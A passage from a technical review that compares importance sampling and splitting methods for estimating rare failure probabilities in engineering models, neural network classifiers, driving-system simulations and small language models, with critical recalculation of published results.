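for standard normal inputs. As long as LₖLₖᵀ is positive definite, the variance exceeds one half in every direction, which guarantees that the estimate has finite variance. The method first climbs to the failure region by fitting the mixture to the best samples without importance weights. This fit is biased but stable, and it only provides a starting point. A second stage uses weights to bring the mixture closer to the perfect proposal q*. An optional normalizing flow can refine the result further, though the guarantee then no longer applies.

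The second stage was tested with two objectives, the usual cross-entropy and a reverse version that averages over the proposal's own samples instead of failing inputs and uses a smooth failure indicator. On a linear score with 100 inputs and p = 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, the reverse version had a coefficient of variation of 0.6% with 100,000 final samples, and the cross-entropy version had 19%. Sixteen components with full covariance matrices have about 82,000 parameters in total, while each training batch contained 25,000 samples.

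The estimates were inaccurate even though their variance was finite. When Lorek and colleagues used the covariance floor in an ordinary cross-entropy method on the same problem, the estimates ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 8 × 10⁻⁴, and their average was one-sixth of the correct value.

The floor also makes some estimates less precise. It is needed only if the failure region extends to infinity in a direction where the proposal is too narrow. In one test, the failure region consists of two small discs, so a narrow tail in the proposal can't make the variance infinite. The unconstrained cross-entropy method had an error of 0.56% on this test, compared with 0.72% for the constrained method. On the Powell function, a test function with 40 inputs, the errors were 0.9% and 4.3%, respectively. The floor mainly improves reliability. The unconstrained method returned zero on the linear score, while the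 constrained method never failed completely in any of the main tests.

An older safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the samples from the input distribution. No importance weight can then exceed 1/λ, and with λ = 0.1 the method needs at most about ten times as many calls as plain Monte Carlo to reach the same variance. In the earlier example with two failure regions on opposite sides, this would cut the relative variance per call from 8 × 10²⁰ to at most 5 million. But only 54 of the 540 samples would come from the input distribution, so almost every run would still miss the second region and return half of p. On the two discs, this safeguard gave an error of 7.5%, ten times that of the new method.

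### A splitting baseline that does no better than plain Monte Carlo

Lorek and colleagues ran subset simulation and state that it had the same budget of 100,000 calls. The next table compares the method's measured coefficients of variation with those expected from the formulas.

| Problem | Inputs | p | Plain Monte Carlo, formula | Subset simulation, formula | Subset simulation, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
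| Two small discs | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 144% | 9% | 145% |
| Powell function | 40 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 56% | 8% | 59% |
| Perturbed neural network | 62 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 41% | 7% | 49% |
| Linear score | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 21% | 6% | 39% |

Subset simulation did no better than plain Monte Carlo on any of these problems. Adaptive multilevel splitting, the other splitting baseline, had errors between 66% and 134% on the same problems. On the linear score, where the formula should be most accurate, subset simulation's measured error was more than six times as large as predicted. Even if the errors at all levels were perfectly correlated, the formula would give only about 11%. The likely explanations are badly tuned moves or a smaller budget than stated, so these results are not good evidence against splitting.

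The published error figures for plain Monte Carlo are wrong too. For the two discs, the paper gives plain Monte Carlo a coefficient of variation of 0.4% and lists it as the most precise baseline, although 16 of its 20 runs found no failures.

The way the comparison counts calls also favours the new method. The 100,000 calls cover only the final sample, and the training batches of 25,000 calls each appear to be extra. Four rounds of training would double the total. In at least some of the tests, Lorek and colleagues trained a single proposal and repeated only the final sampling 20 times. In those tests, the coefficient of variation doesn't include variation between training runs, and a proposal that missed a failure region would miss it in all 20 repetitions.

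### When a few hundred calls are all there is

Splitting is practically useless when one simulation takes several hours, because even a few thousand calls are then too many. With 300 calls and p = 10⁻³, subset simulation can use about 107 particles per level, of which ten or eleven survive, and the formula gives an error of 87%. At p = 10⁻⁶, it can use 55 particles per level, of which five or six survive, and the formula gives an error above 180%. With the same 300 calls, importance sampling from a known design point would have an error of about 13% on the linear example, but finding that point also takes calls.

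The usual solution is a surrogate, a fast approximation of the score fitted to the model calls made so far. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, which predicts the score at any input together with an uncertainty. This gives a probability π(x) that input x fails. The method draws ten million inputs from the input distribution, weights each by π(x) raised to the power 0.97, and places a narrow normal distribution around each one. The weighted sum of these distributions is the proposal, and building it takes no further model calls.

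In each round, the method draws five new inputs, mostly from this proposal and otherwise from the input distribution, runs the simulator on them, and refits the surrogate. The share from the input distribution decreases slowly, so that with unlimited rounds the method would explore every region. It uses every simulator call both to build the surrogate and to estimate p, whereas earlier approaches often divide their calls between the two tasks.

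On a cantilever beam with four inputs and p = 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate was accurate after about 75 calls. On a shaft under bending and torsion, with five inputs and p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, it was accurate after fewer than 100 calls. Two test functions with two inputs took between one hundred and a few hundred calls. The beam and shaft models are simple closed formulas, which are much easier to fit with a Gaussian process than the output of a typical large simulation.

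The final estimate has a weakness that these examples don't reveal. It adds two terms: the failure probability according to the surrogate ŝ, computed from a very large number of surrogate evaluations, and a correction

(1/n) Σᵢ (1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0} − 1{ŝ(xᵢ) ≥ 0}) w(xᵢ),

computed from the n real model calls. Renganathan and Booth describe the sum as unbiased. That would be true if the calls in the correction were new, but the method has already used them to fit the surrogate. A Gaussian process without a noise term, as in their formulas, passes exactly through its training data. Every term of the correction is then zero, and the result depends on the surrogate alone. A user could avoid this by reserving some calls for the correction.

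The method also has limits when failures are very rare or there are many inputs. At p = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, only about 47 of the ten million initial inputs lie in the failure region, and at p = 10⁻⁹ there would probably be none. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that both Gaussian processes and this kind of density estimate scale poorly with dimension. They compared their method with other surrogate-based importance sampling but not with splitting. Splitting can also use a surrogate, as it does in several papers they cite, so their results are better evidence for using a surrogate than for choosing importance sampling over splitting.

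### The results side by side

The next table compares the new adaptive methods by their efficiency relative to plain Monte Carlo. The last column gives subset simulation's relative efficiency, calculated from the formula. Renganathan and Booth show their errors only in graphs, so the table omits their method.

| Method | Problem | Inputs | p | Calls per run | Relative error | Efficiency (plain Monte Carlo = 1) | Subset simulation, formula |
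|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset adaptive importance sampling | Four failure regions | 2 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 | 3.3% | 1,200 | 28 |
| | Linear score | 20 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 120,000 | 1.0% | 340 | 12 |
| | Linear score | 80 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 120,000 | 5.2% | 14 | 12 |
| Safe cross-entropy | Two opposite regions | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,000 | 4.7% | 3 million | 16,000 |
| | Heat conduction | 10 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,000 | 3.5% | 400,000 | 1,700 |
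| Constrained mixtures, training not counted | Two small discs | 2 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | 0.7% | 40,000 | 240 |
| | Powell function | 40 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 4.3% | 170 | 55 |
| | Linear score | 100 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 0.6% | 1,100 | 12 |

With up to 20 inputs, adaptive importance sampling is about 28 to 240 times as efficient as subset simulation should be. Uncounted calls or an optimistic choice of settings can't explain a gap this large, and it agrees with the calculations on the linear example. With 40 or more inputs, the results range from rough equality to a factor of about 90, but the total for the method with the largest advantage omits its training calls.

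The problems with many inputs are also easier than they look. One of them adds random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 image classifier in 62 groups. To save computing time, Lorek and colleagues replaced the change in the network's loss with a first-order approximation, which is a linear function of the 62 inputs. As with the linear score, only one direction then matters, so an error of 0.7% on this problem is weak evidence of accuracy on real networks. The same applies to a larger version with 174 inputs.

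The exception is the Powell function, which is a sum over ten groups of four inputs. The threshold implies that failure occurs when this sum is unusually small, which requires all ten groups to contribute little at the same time. Constrained mixtures also had their smallest advantage on this function, a factor of three over the formula for subset simulation, not counting training. The steel plate with 869 inputs, on which the subspace method beat subset simulation, remains the better evidence for importance sampling in a realistic model with many inputs, but the subspace method needs gradients.

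Another weakness of most of these tests, which the 2007 exercise reduced, is that the inventors of a method choose the problems, tune their own method and run the competitors with standard settings. Lorek and colleagues ran one of the few tests of somebody else's new method, using a public implementation of safe cross-entropy sampling on three problems. Its estimate was within about 2% of the true value with two inputs, and 12% too low on a version of the Powell function with four inputs. With 40 inputs, it returned 9 × 10⁻²⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The fault may lie in the third-party code rather than the method, though an engineer who used the same code would have obtained the same answer.

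## What do comparisons on image classifiers and driving systems show?

Image classifiers differ from engineering models in that they run quickly, supply gradients through back-propagation, and have from hundreds to more than a hundred thousand inputs. Most of the tests below compare either splitting or importance sampling with plain Monte Carlo or a formal verifier, so the choice between splitting and importance sampling has to be based partly on calculation.

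### Splitting against ten billion random inputs

Webb and colleagues set aside the cross-entropy method because importance sampling scales poorly, and their main experiments compare splitting only with plain Monte Carlo. The first experiment used the small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It tested 500 properties of this network, each a statement about its output for all inputs within given limits. Formal verifiers had already shown that 328 of these properties hold and that at least one input violates each of the other 172. Inputs were drawn uniformly from within the limits. Splitting used 10,000 particles, set each level to keep the tenth of particles closest to a violation, and ran 1,000 Markov chain moves per particle at each level. Plain Monte Carlo drew 10¹⁰ samples for each property.

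Splitting and plain Monte Carlo both returned estimates of zero for all 328 properties that cannot be violated. Splitting found a violation of each of the other 172, while plain Monte Carlo missed eight. Where plain Monte Carlo found enough violations to give a good estimate, the two methods' estimates agreed closely. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain Monte Carlo.

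If a property cannot be violated, splitting would keep raising the level indefinitely without reaching failure. Webb and colleagues therefore end the run and return zero once the running estimate falls below a set minimum. Finding a violation proves that the property fails, but a zero means only that the estimated probability is below the minimum.

The timings compare runs of very different accuracy. Each level of splitting moves 10,000 particles 1,000 times, which takes 10 million calls, so estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes six levels and about 60 million calls. If 1,000 moves make the particles practically independent, the squared relative error is 54/10,000, and multiplying it by the number of calls gives 324,000. The same product for plain Monte Carlo is a million, so splitting is only about three times as efficient at this probability. The next table repeats the calculation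 for other failure probabilities, and for 100 moves, since Webb and colleagues found that the number of moves made little difference on this network.

| p | Efficiency with 1,000 moves (plain Monte Carlo = 1) | Efficiency with 100 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 31 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 770,000 | 7.7 million |

The speed-up that Webb and colleagues report for common violations therefore arises only because they ran plain Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples whatever the probability. When p = 0.01, about 10,000 samples already give a relative error of 10%. Splitting does have an advantage for the rarest properties, including the eight that plain Monte Carlo missed.

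This network has only six inputs, so dimension is no reason to avoid importance sampling either. The engineering results suggest that an adaptive method would have needed far fewer calls to the network than splitting, if it found all the failure regions.

### More inputs, more moves

Webb and colleagues then trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added uniform noise of at most ε to every pixel and again used 10,000 particles for splitting. On MNIST, which has 784 inputs, 250 moves per level gave acceptably accurate estimates and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, needed more moves for comparable accuracy, and they tried up to 2,000. The number of moves mattered more when failures were rarer.

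The theory of Markov chain moves predicts this, because the moves were an ordinary random walk. For standard normal inputs, such a walk needs about 2,400 proposals per independent sample in 784 dimensions and about 9,300 in 3,072. These figures are only a guide, because the noise here was uniform and an estimate can stabilize before the particles are fully independent. Still, the normal-preserving move might not have needed the extra steps.

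The largest test used a DenseNet, a convolutional network with about two million parameters, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour images in 100 classes. Memory limited splitting to 300 particles at a time. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes and agreed with plain Monte Carlo where that was feasible. The error bars, which Webb and colleagues stress are barely visible, show three standard errors of an average over 30 runs, so the standard deviation of a single run is nearly twice the length of such a bar. By the ideal formula, one run with 300 particles has an error of at least 42% at p = 10⁻⁶, which is hard to see on a logarithmic scale that covers many orders of magnitude.

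Webb and colleagues also tracked the failure probability of an MNIST network during training meant to make it robust to noise of up to ε = 0.1. Failures at ε = 0.2 became rarer, but failures at ε = 0.3 started to become more common after about 20 passes through the training data, so the training had begun to make the network less robust to noise of that size. The formal method used in the training could not certify the network at these larger values because it ran out of memory. They treated every splitting estimate below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. Probabilities near that limit are too small to check by plain Monte Carlo, but the trend does not depend on them.

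### Testing against a threshold

Tit and colleagues test only whether p is below a critical value p_c that the user chooses. They use worst-particle splitting, in which the number of replacements is, in the ideal case, Poisson with mean N ln(1/p). The test has four steps.

1. Choose p_c and an acceptable probability α of certifying a network whose failure probability is really above p_c.
2. Find the smallest number m such that a Poisson variable with mean N ln(1/p_c) reaches m with probability at most α.
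3. Run worst-particle splitting. If every particle fails before m replacements are complete, stop and refuse the certificate.
4. If m replacements pass without this happening, certify the network for this image.

For p_c = 10⁻³⁰ and α = 1%, the limit m is 1,470 replacements with 20 particles but only 167 with two, so Tit and colleagues use two particles in their experiments. The new particle makes t moves after each replacement, so the number of model calls is about t times the number of replacements.

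Two particles would be far too few to estimate p. If p is 10⁻¹⁵, a run makes about 69 replacements. The usual estimate, (1 − 1/N)ᴿ with N = 2 and R = 69, is then 1.7 × 10⁻²¹, about 600,000 times too low. The estimator is unbiased only because rare runs with few replacements give very large values. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 3,450 particles and, at 20 moves per replacement, 2.4 million calls. The threshold test with p_c = 10⁻¹⁵ and α = 1% stops after at most 90 replacements, or 1,800 calls.

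The test takes less than a thousandth of the computation because it tolerates an error of several orders of magnitude when p is far from the threshold. Closer to the threshold, it often fails to certify a network even though p is low enough. With the same limit of 90 replacements, an image with p = 10⁻¹⁷ passes in about 10% of runs, one with p = 10⁻²⁰ in about 60%, and one with p = 10⁻²⁵ in about 99%. For a safety test, wrongly withholding a certificate is a better error than wrongly granting one, and a user who needs a more accurate test can add particles.

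Plain Monte Carlo can also test against a threshold p_c, but at α = 1% it needs about 4.6/p_c samples with no failures, which is 4.6 × 10¹⁵ calls for p_c = 10⁻¹⁵. The number of calls the splitting test needs grows only like ln(1/p_c).

The algorithm of Tit and colleagues uses the same formula to estimate p even when it does not issue a certificate. With two particles, this estimate is unreliable. If p is 10⁻⁶, the typical output is about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

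*SCARCE* (2026), a method built on subset simulation, likewise bases its stopping rules and upper bound on the last level. It gives the number of samples as proportional to N log(1/p), which holds for a fixed number of particles N but not for a fixed relative error. It describes the fraction of survivors in subset simulation as fixed at every earlier level and the fraction of failures at the last level as the only random quantity, but the levels themselves are also random. With 1,000 independent particles per level and p = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the error from the last fraction alone is about 3%, while the total error is about 23%, so an error bar based only on the last fraction would be far too narrow.

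### Nine missed violations and a hundred ImageNet pictures

Tit and colleagues checked their test on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They used five properties per network, for a total of 225 cases. They ran the test with two particles, 40 moves per replacement and a threshold of 10⁻⁵⁰, and compared its decisions with those of ERAN, a verification tool that, in the mode they used, can settle a property exactly given enough time.

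| | ERAN: certified | ERAN: not certified | ERAN: infeasible | ERAN: out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting: certified | 107 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting: not certified | 0 | 103 | 4 | 0 |

The splitting test certified every network and property that ERAN did, and it was faster on four of the five properties. It also certified nine of the 112 cases that ERAN rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these nine errors to a threshold that was too high, and report that ten repeated runs gave the same decisions.

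This explanation is doubtful. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a violating region with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰ would have to be narrower than about 10⁻¹⁰ of the input range in at least one direction. That is finer than the roughly seven significant digits that neural networks usually compute with. The violations might lie exactly on a boundary and have no volume. It seems at least as likely that the particles moved towards a local maximum of the score where no violation occurs and stayed there. Two particles can't explore several regions at once, since each replacement is a copy of the only other particle. Identical decisions in ten runs don't distinguish these explanations, because a misleading score can trap the particles in every run.

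The MNIST comparison used a faster ERAN mode that fails to certify some robust images. With four networks and uniform noise of at most 0.015 per pixel, ERAN certified 82% of cases and splitting certified 99%. With noise of up to 0.1, ERAN certified 22% and splitting 85%. At this larger noise, ERAN took nearly nine seconds per image and splitting took about one. ERAN's certificates hold against adversaries as well as random noise, so the gap between the two methods' percentages includes images that are vulnerable only to an adversary.

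The ImageNet test used MobileNet and ResNet50, with 100 images that each classified correctly. It used a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, two particles, and 20 moves per replacement.

| Network | Largest noise per pixel | Average model calls per image | Seconds per image | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 1,388 | 21 | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 1,274 | 19 | 64% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 1,037 | 15 | 50% |
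| ResNet50 | 0.02 | 1,537 | 34 | 81% |
| ResNet50 | 0.03 | 1,434 | 31 | 71% |
| ResNet50 | 0.06 | 1,160 | 26 | 59% |

The number of calls falls as the noise increases, because failing images end the run early. MobileNet processed only about 67 images a second on a data-centre graphics card, since each call had to wait for the one before.

No independent method checked the ImageNet certificates, and plain Monte Carlo can't reach 10⁻¹⁵. The theory of splitting gives some reason to trust them. Tit and colleagues use the normal-preserving move, which extra inputs do not slow down if failure depends on a few directions, so 20 moves are plausibly enough even with 150,528 inputs. However, if the moves are too few, the new particle stays close to its parent, the level rises more slowly than it should, and the run is more likely to reach m replacements and wrongly certify the network. A user should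 therefore repeat a sample of the tests with many more moves.

Tit and colleagues calculate that their method takes about four orders of magnitude fewer calls than that of Webb and colleagues, but most of this saving comes from using fewer particles, which makes the estimate less accurate. They compare one step of the older method, in which 1,000 particles make 1,000 moves each, with one replacement in theirs, in which one particle makes 50 moves, a ratio of 20,000. But one step of the older method lowers the probability tenfold, and the newer method needs about 4.6 replacements to do the same with two particles, so the ratio for an equal reduction is about 4,300. Using two particles instead of 1,000 accounts for a factor of 500, and using fewer moves accounts for the remaining factor of about nine.

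### What gradients can save

Both groups named gradient-based moves as the obvious way to speed up splitting. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* takes up this idea with a gradient-based estimator that it describes as highly efficient.

The linear example suggests how much gradients could improve splitting. With the gradient, one could draw perfect fresh samples above any level, which would cut the number of calls by a factor of about 3.5 for subset simulation and 19 for worst-particle splitting. The time needed to compute the gradients would offset some of this gain. Real networks are not linear, so a gradient-based move would help less where the gradient changes quickly, though it might help more where an ordinary move hardly ever succeeds.

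Gradients can save much more in importance sampling because they help find the design point. For a classifier, an adversarial attack can find this point.

### Importance sampling aimed by attacks

Tit and Furon use adversarial attacks to guide importance sampling. They compare this method with the cross-entropy method, the first-order reliability method and its second-order counterpart, which also accounts for the curvature of the failure boundary. They report accurate estimates for a variety of networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on effective attacks and cannot handle inputs as high-dimensional as ImageNet images.

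The first limitation arises because a sideways error increases the required sample size. The design point is nearest in Euclidean distance, but many attacks limit the largest change to any one pixel. The simplest of these moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the score is linear and the components of its gradient vary like draws from a normal distribution, the attack's direction is about 37 degrees away from the gradient, and it reaches the failure boundary about 25% further from the origin than the design point. With the boundary at 4.753, the sideways error is c = 3.6. By the variance formula, importance sampling centred there would need about 260 million calls for a 10% error, more than plain Monte Carlo. The relative entropy law gives a smaller increase, but it still multiplies the required sample size by about 600. An attack that searches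 for the smallest Euclidean change avoids most of this error.

By the same calculation, c stays below one only if the average error per input is smaller than 1/√d, so the tolerance shrinks as the number of pixels grows. In units of the noise's standard deviation, it is 0.036 for MNIST, 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet.

For ImageNet, importance sampling may work poorly even from an exact design point. The design point is close to the clean image, perhaps five standard deviations away, while typical noisy images are √d standard deviations away, which is 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Importance sampling from the design point adds the same faint pattern to every noisy image. This works if a pattern that causes an error on the clean image also causes errors on noisy ones. There is less reason to expect this when the noisy images are further away, because the network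 may respond to quite different features there. If the most effective direction among noisy images is 60 degrees from the one that the attack found, the required sample size grows about 10,000-fold. This probably explains much of why ImageNet is out of reach. Better attacks on the clean image would not solve the problem, but it might be solved by taking gradients at noisy images, as in the subspace method of Uribe and colleagues.

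The cross-entropy method is a natural baseline, but its performance depends on which parameters it fits. A normal proposal with a full covariance matrix has about 308,000 parameters for MNIST and 4.7 million for CIFAR-10, so it would fail with any ordinary sample size. A version that fits only the mean is much more competitive. By the rule of about 30d samples per round, its four rounds on the linear example would take about 94,000 calls with 784 inputs and 370,000 with 3,072. Subset simulation needs about 104,000 in both cases. The claim that the method is unsuitable for image classifiers is therefore too strong for MNIST, where a well-chosen version of it should roughly match splitting.

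Karim Tit's thesis, *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), similarly stresses how hard it is to apply classical reliability methods to high-dimensional data. Its main results include a new algorithm for applying importance sampling to differentiable classifiers.

Thales' open-source package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) implements this approach for PyTorch networks. It includes plain Monte Carlo, the first-order method and importance sampling. The last two require a search for the design point, and users can choose among several search methods, including a Newton search and adversarial attacks. The package can repeat each experiment, but repetitions that share a wrong design point may all give similar estimates that are too low. A more useful check would be to run two different searches and compare how far their points lie from the origin.

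### A traffic-sign classifier

For driving, *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling* (Arief, Cen and colleagues) tests importance sampling on MicronNet, a compact classifier of German traffic signs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 inputs, and each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise.

Deep importance sampling begins like the upper-bound method of *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. It trains a small neural network, with 72 units in four layers, to predict which inputs MicronNet gets wrong, and builds a proposal from that network's dominating points, as Bai and colleagues did for piecewise linear models. It then runs MicronNet on the samples, whereas the upper-bound method scores them with the small network alone. Errors in the small network can therefore make deep importance sampling's proposal inefficient, but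 they do not change what the weighted average estimates.

Arief and colleagues compared both methods with plain Monte Carlo by the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error.

| Method | Samples, noise 0.3 | Estimate relative to plain Monte Carlo | Samples, noise 0.2 | Estimate relative to plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 90,239 | 1 | 18,181,798 | 1 |
| Deep importance sampling | 44,204 | 0.91 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
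| Upper-bound method | 21,203 | 10.0 | 118,370 | 14.3 |

At the lower noise level, where p is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, plain Monte Carlo used 43 times as many samples as deep importance sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, an earlier version of the same work, gives the same ratio. Both estimates were close to the plain Monte Carlo values, even though the problem has over a thousand inputs.

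However, the count leaves out the preparation. The 40,000 training images add about a tenth to the total at the lower noise level and nearly cancel the saving at the higher one. The search for dominating points is a much larger omission. Arief and colleagues stopped it at 100 points, after 72 hours. Webb and colleagues ran five million images an hour through their DenseNet, and at that speed the 18 million plain Monte Carlo samples would take less than four hours. The search saves time only if each model call is slow, or if p is so small that plain Monte Carlo would need several hundred million calls.

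The search also left the set of dominating points incomplete. Arief and colleagues say there are far more than 100, so the guarantee that comes with a complete set does not apply. The estimates were accurate anyway, which suggests that the first 100 points covered most of the failure probability, or at least directions close to it. Without the plain Monte Carlo result, a user could not have known that the estimates were accurate.

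The small network's accuracy is another reason to doubt the learned region. It predicted with 96.5% accuracy whether MicronNet would correctly classify an image without noise. MicronNet classifies 98.7% of the benchmark correctly, so always predicting success would be more accurate, unless the training set contained extra failures. Arief (2025) concedes in the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* that in practice one may not know whether the approximation of the failure set is accurate. He addresses this with the upper-bound method.

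On this problem, the upper bound offers little advantage over plain Monte Carlo. At the lower noise level, the bound was about 8 × 10⁻⁵. It required 40,000 calls to MicronNet, all for training, because its 118,370 samples pass only through the small network. Plain Monte Carlo can show with 95% confidence that p is below the same bound if about 38,000 samples contain no failures, which has an 81% chance of happening at the true p. The learned bound would become worthwhile at much smaller probabilities, provided that the training data still contained enough failures to learn from.

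Arief and colleagues did not test splitting. For p = 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ and a 10% error, the error formula with γ = 3 gives about 86,000 calls for subset simulation, a fifth of the calls that deep importance sampling made after its 72-hour search. The formula often gives too low a figure, so the true number could well be several times higher. Even so, the comparison gives no reason to prefer importance sampling for this classifier, and splitting would need neither a second network nor an optimisation solver.

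### Driving scenarios

A traffic-sign classifier is one component of a driving system, and tests of the whole system usually run a simulator whose inputs describe how other road users behave. Arief and colleagues quote a rate of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles of driving, so estimating that rate to within 10% through road tests alone would take about eight billion miles.

Early work on importance sampling for driving dealt with narrow situations, such as a car changing lanes in front of the vehicle under test. A few variables, such as the gap and the speed difference, describe the encounter. Arief and colleagues credit these methods with savings of orders of magnitude, but note that they only handle problems of relatively low dimension and require some knowledge of the system. Both restrictions are consistent with the theory, and the savings are plausible with so few inputs. At ten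 seconds per simulation, the cross-entropy method would need about 13 hours on one machine for the linear example, while subset simulation would need 12 days.

In 2020, Aman Sinha, Matthew O'Kelly and co-authors proposed neural bridge sampling, which is closer to splitting. It replaces the sharp levels with smooth targets that penalise inputs by how far they fall short of failure. If u(x) is the shortfall, which is zero for failing inputs and −s(x) for the rest, each target has a density proportional to

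f(x) exp(−βu(x)),

and β grows from one target to the next. Markov chain moves that use the gradient of the score carry the samples along. At each step, the method needs the ratio between the normalising constants of two neighbouring targets. Averaging the weights of samples from the first target alone would give a noisy answer if few of them are typical of the second. Bridge sampling uses samples from both. When β increases by Δ, the ratio is

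(average of exp(−Δu/2) over the first samples) / (average of exp(Δu/2) over the second samples).

The number of inputs affects the method only through the moves, as in sequential importance sampling. The "neural" part is a normalizing flow that reshapes the space so neighbouring targets overlap more.

Sinha and co-authors compared neural bridge sampling with adaptive multilevel splitting and plain Monte Carlo on simulated problems, including car racing by learned agents, and found smaller errors than with splitting. This is evidence that gradients and smooth levels can improve on ordinary splitting. It is little evidence about importance sampling with a fitted proposal, because neural bridge sampling, like splitting, moves a population of samples toward failure. The method would lose part of its benefit on a driving simulator that provides no gradients.

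*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving systems, recommends subset simulation, a form of splitting, for estimating the failure probability of black-box systems in rare but realistic traffic. The procedure first learns a distribution of scenarios from real traffic data, then runs scenarios in simulation and gives each a risk score. Subset simulation with adaptive Markov chain moves then generates increasingly dangerous scenarios. Practitioners consulted for the review said they already use similar techniques, but named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

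This complaint is consistent with the theory. A distribution learned from traffic data is rarely standard normal, so the normal-preserving move can be used only if the learned model generates scenarios from normal variables, as a normalizing flow does. Otherwise, test teams may have to use a random walk. Crashes can also happen in many unrelated ways, and a risk score that rises quickly for low-speed near misses can draw the particles away from rarer, more serious collisions. Test teams can check for the first problem by comparing acceptance rates and repeated estimates as they add variables to the scenario. The second problem calls for separate scores or runs for different types of collision.

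## What do comparisons on language models show?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input may be random, or the model may draw each new token at random from the probabilities it computes, so that one prompt can lead to many different completions. Researchers have studied these two cases separately, and no one has yet tested splitting and importance sampling on the same distribution.

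### Rare tokens from random inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a task on random inputs that later work has reused. Each input is a sequence of 21 to 34 tokens, nearly all drawn independently. The model outputs the token with the largest logit, and it fails if that token is a particular target token. The eight input distributions include hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. The models are small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

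For every model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and chose 256 target tokens with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two of the hexadecimal cases had fewer than 256 such tokens. They then gave each method about 65,000 model calls per target. With that many calls, plain Monte Carlo would find an average of 0.7 failures at p = 10⁻⁵ and almost none at 10⁻⁹.

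Their simpler importance sampler keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities. At position i, it draws token x with probability proportional to

fᵢ(x) exp(gᵢ(x)/θ),

where fᵢ is the original distribution, gᵢ(x) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to having token x in that position, and θ is a temperature that controls how strongly the proposal tilts. The sampler updates the gradients over 256 rounds and averages the importance sampling estimates from all of them. The proposal has up to 1.6 million adjustable numbers, one for each token at each position, but every gradient supplies a value for all of them.

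Because this sampler treats positions separately, it misses cases where the target appears only after a certain combination of tokens. The other sampler uses a proposal proportional to f(x) exp(z(x)/θ), where z(x) is the target's logit for the whole input. A Markov chain draws from it by replacing one token at a time, with gradients suggesting promising replacements. The chain doesn't provide the proposal's normalising constant, so Wu and Hilton estimate that from the same samples. The result is the weighted share of samples that fail,

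p̂ = Σ 1{xᵢ fails} exp(−z(xᵢ)/θ) / Σ exp(−z(xᵢ)/θ).

The estimate is now biased. Ordinary inputs have the largest weights, so if the chain rarely visits them, the denominator is too small and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from other steps.

Their third method needs no failing input. Just before choosing a token, the network represents the input as 512 numbers, called activations. The method records these for 65,536 random inputs and transforms them so that they are uncorrelated with variance one. It then splits each activation vector into a part along one direction and a remainder. The direction points to the shortest vector that produces the target token, which is the design point in this space. Combining every part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the fraction of them for which the target has the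 largest logit.

Recombination assumes that the two parts are independent, but rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers, so much of its error is bias.

They scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. This loss is infinite for p̂ = 0, so they first passed each method's estimates through a curve ap̂ᶜ + b, fitted to the known probabilities of the other target tokens. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the Markov chain sampler, 1.92 for the independent-token sampler, 2.16 for recombination and 2.62 for the best constant estimate. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The independent-token sampler was the best method on the one-layer model and got worse with each added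 layer, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026) added splitting to the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Each particle is a vector of 512 activations, whereas in earlier work on image classifiers each particle was an image. A particle's score is the target's logit minus the largest other logit.

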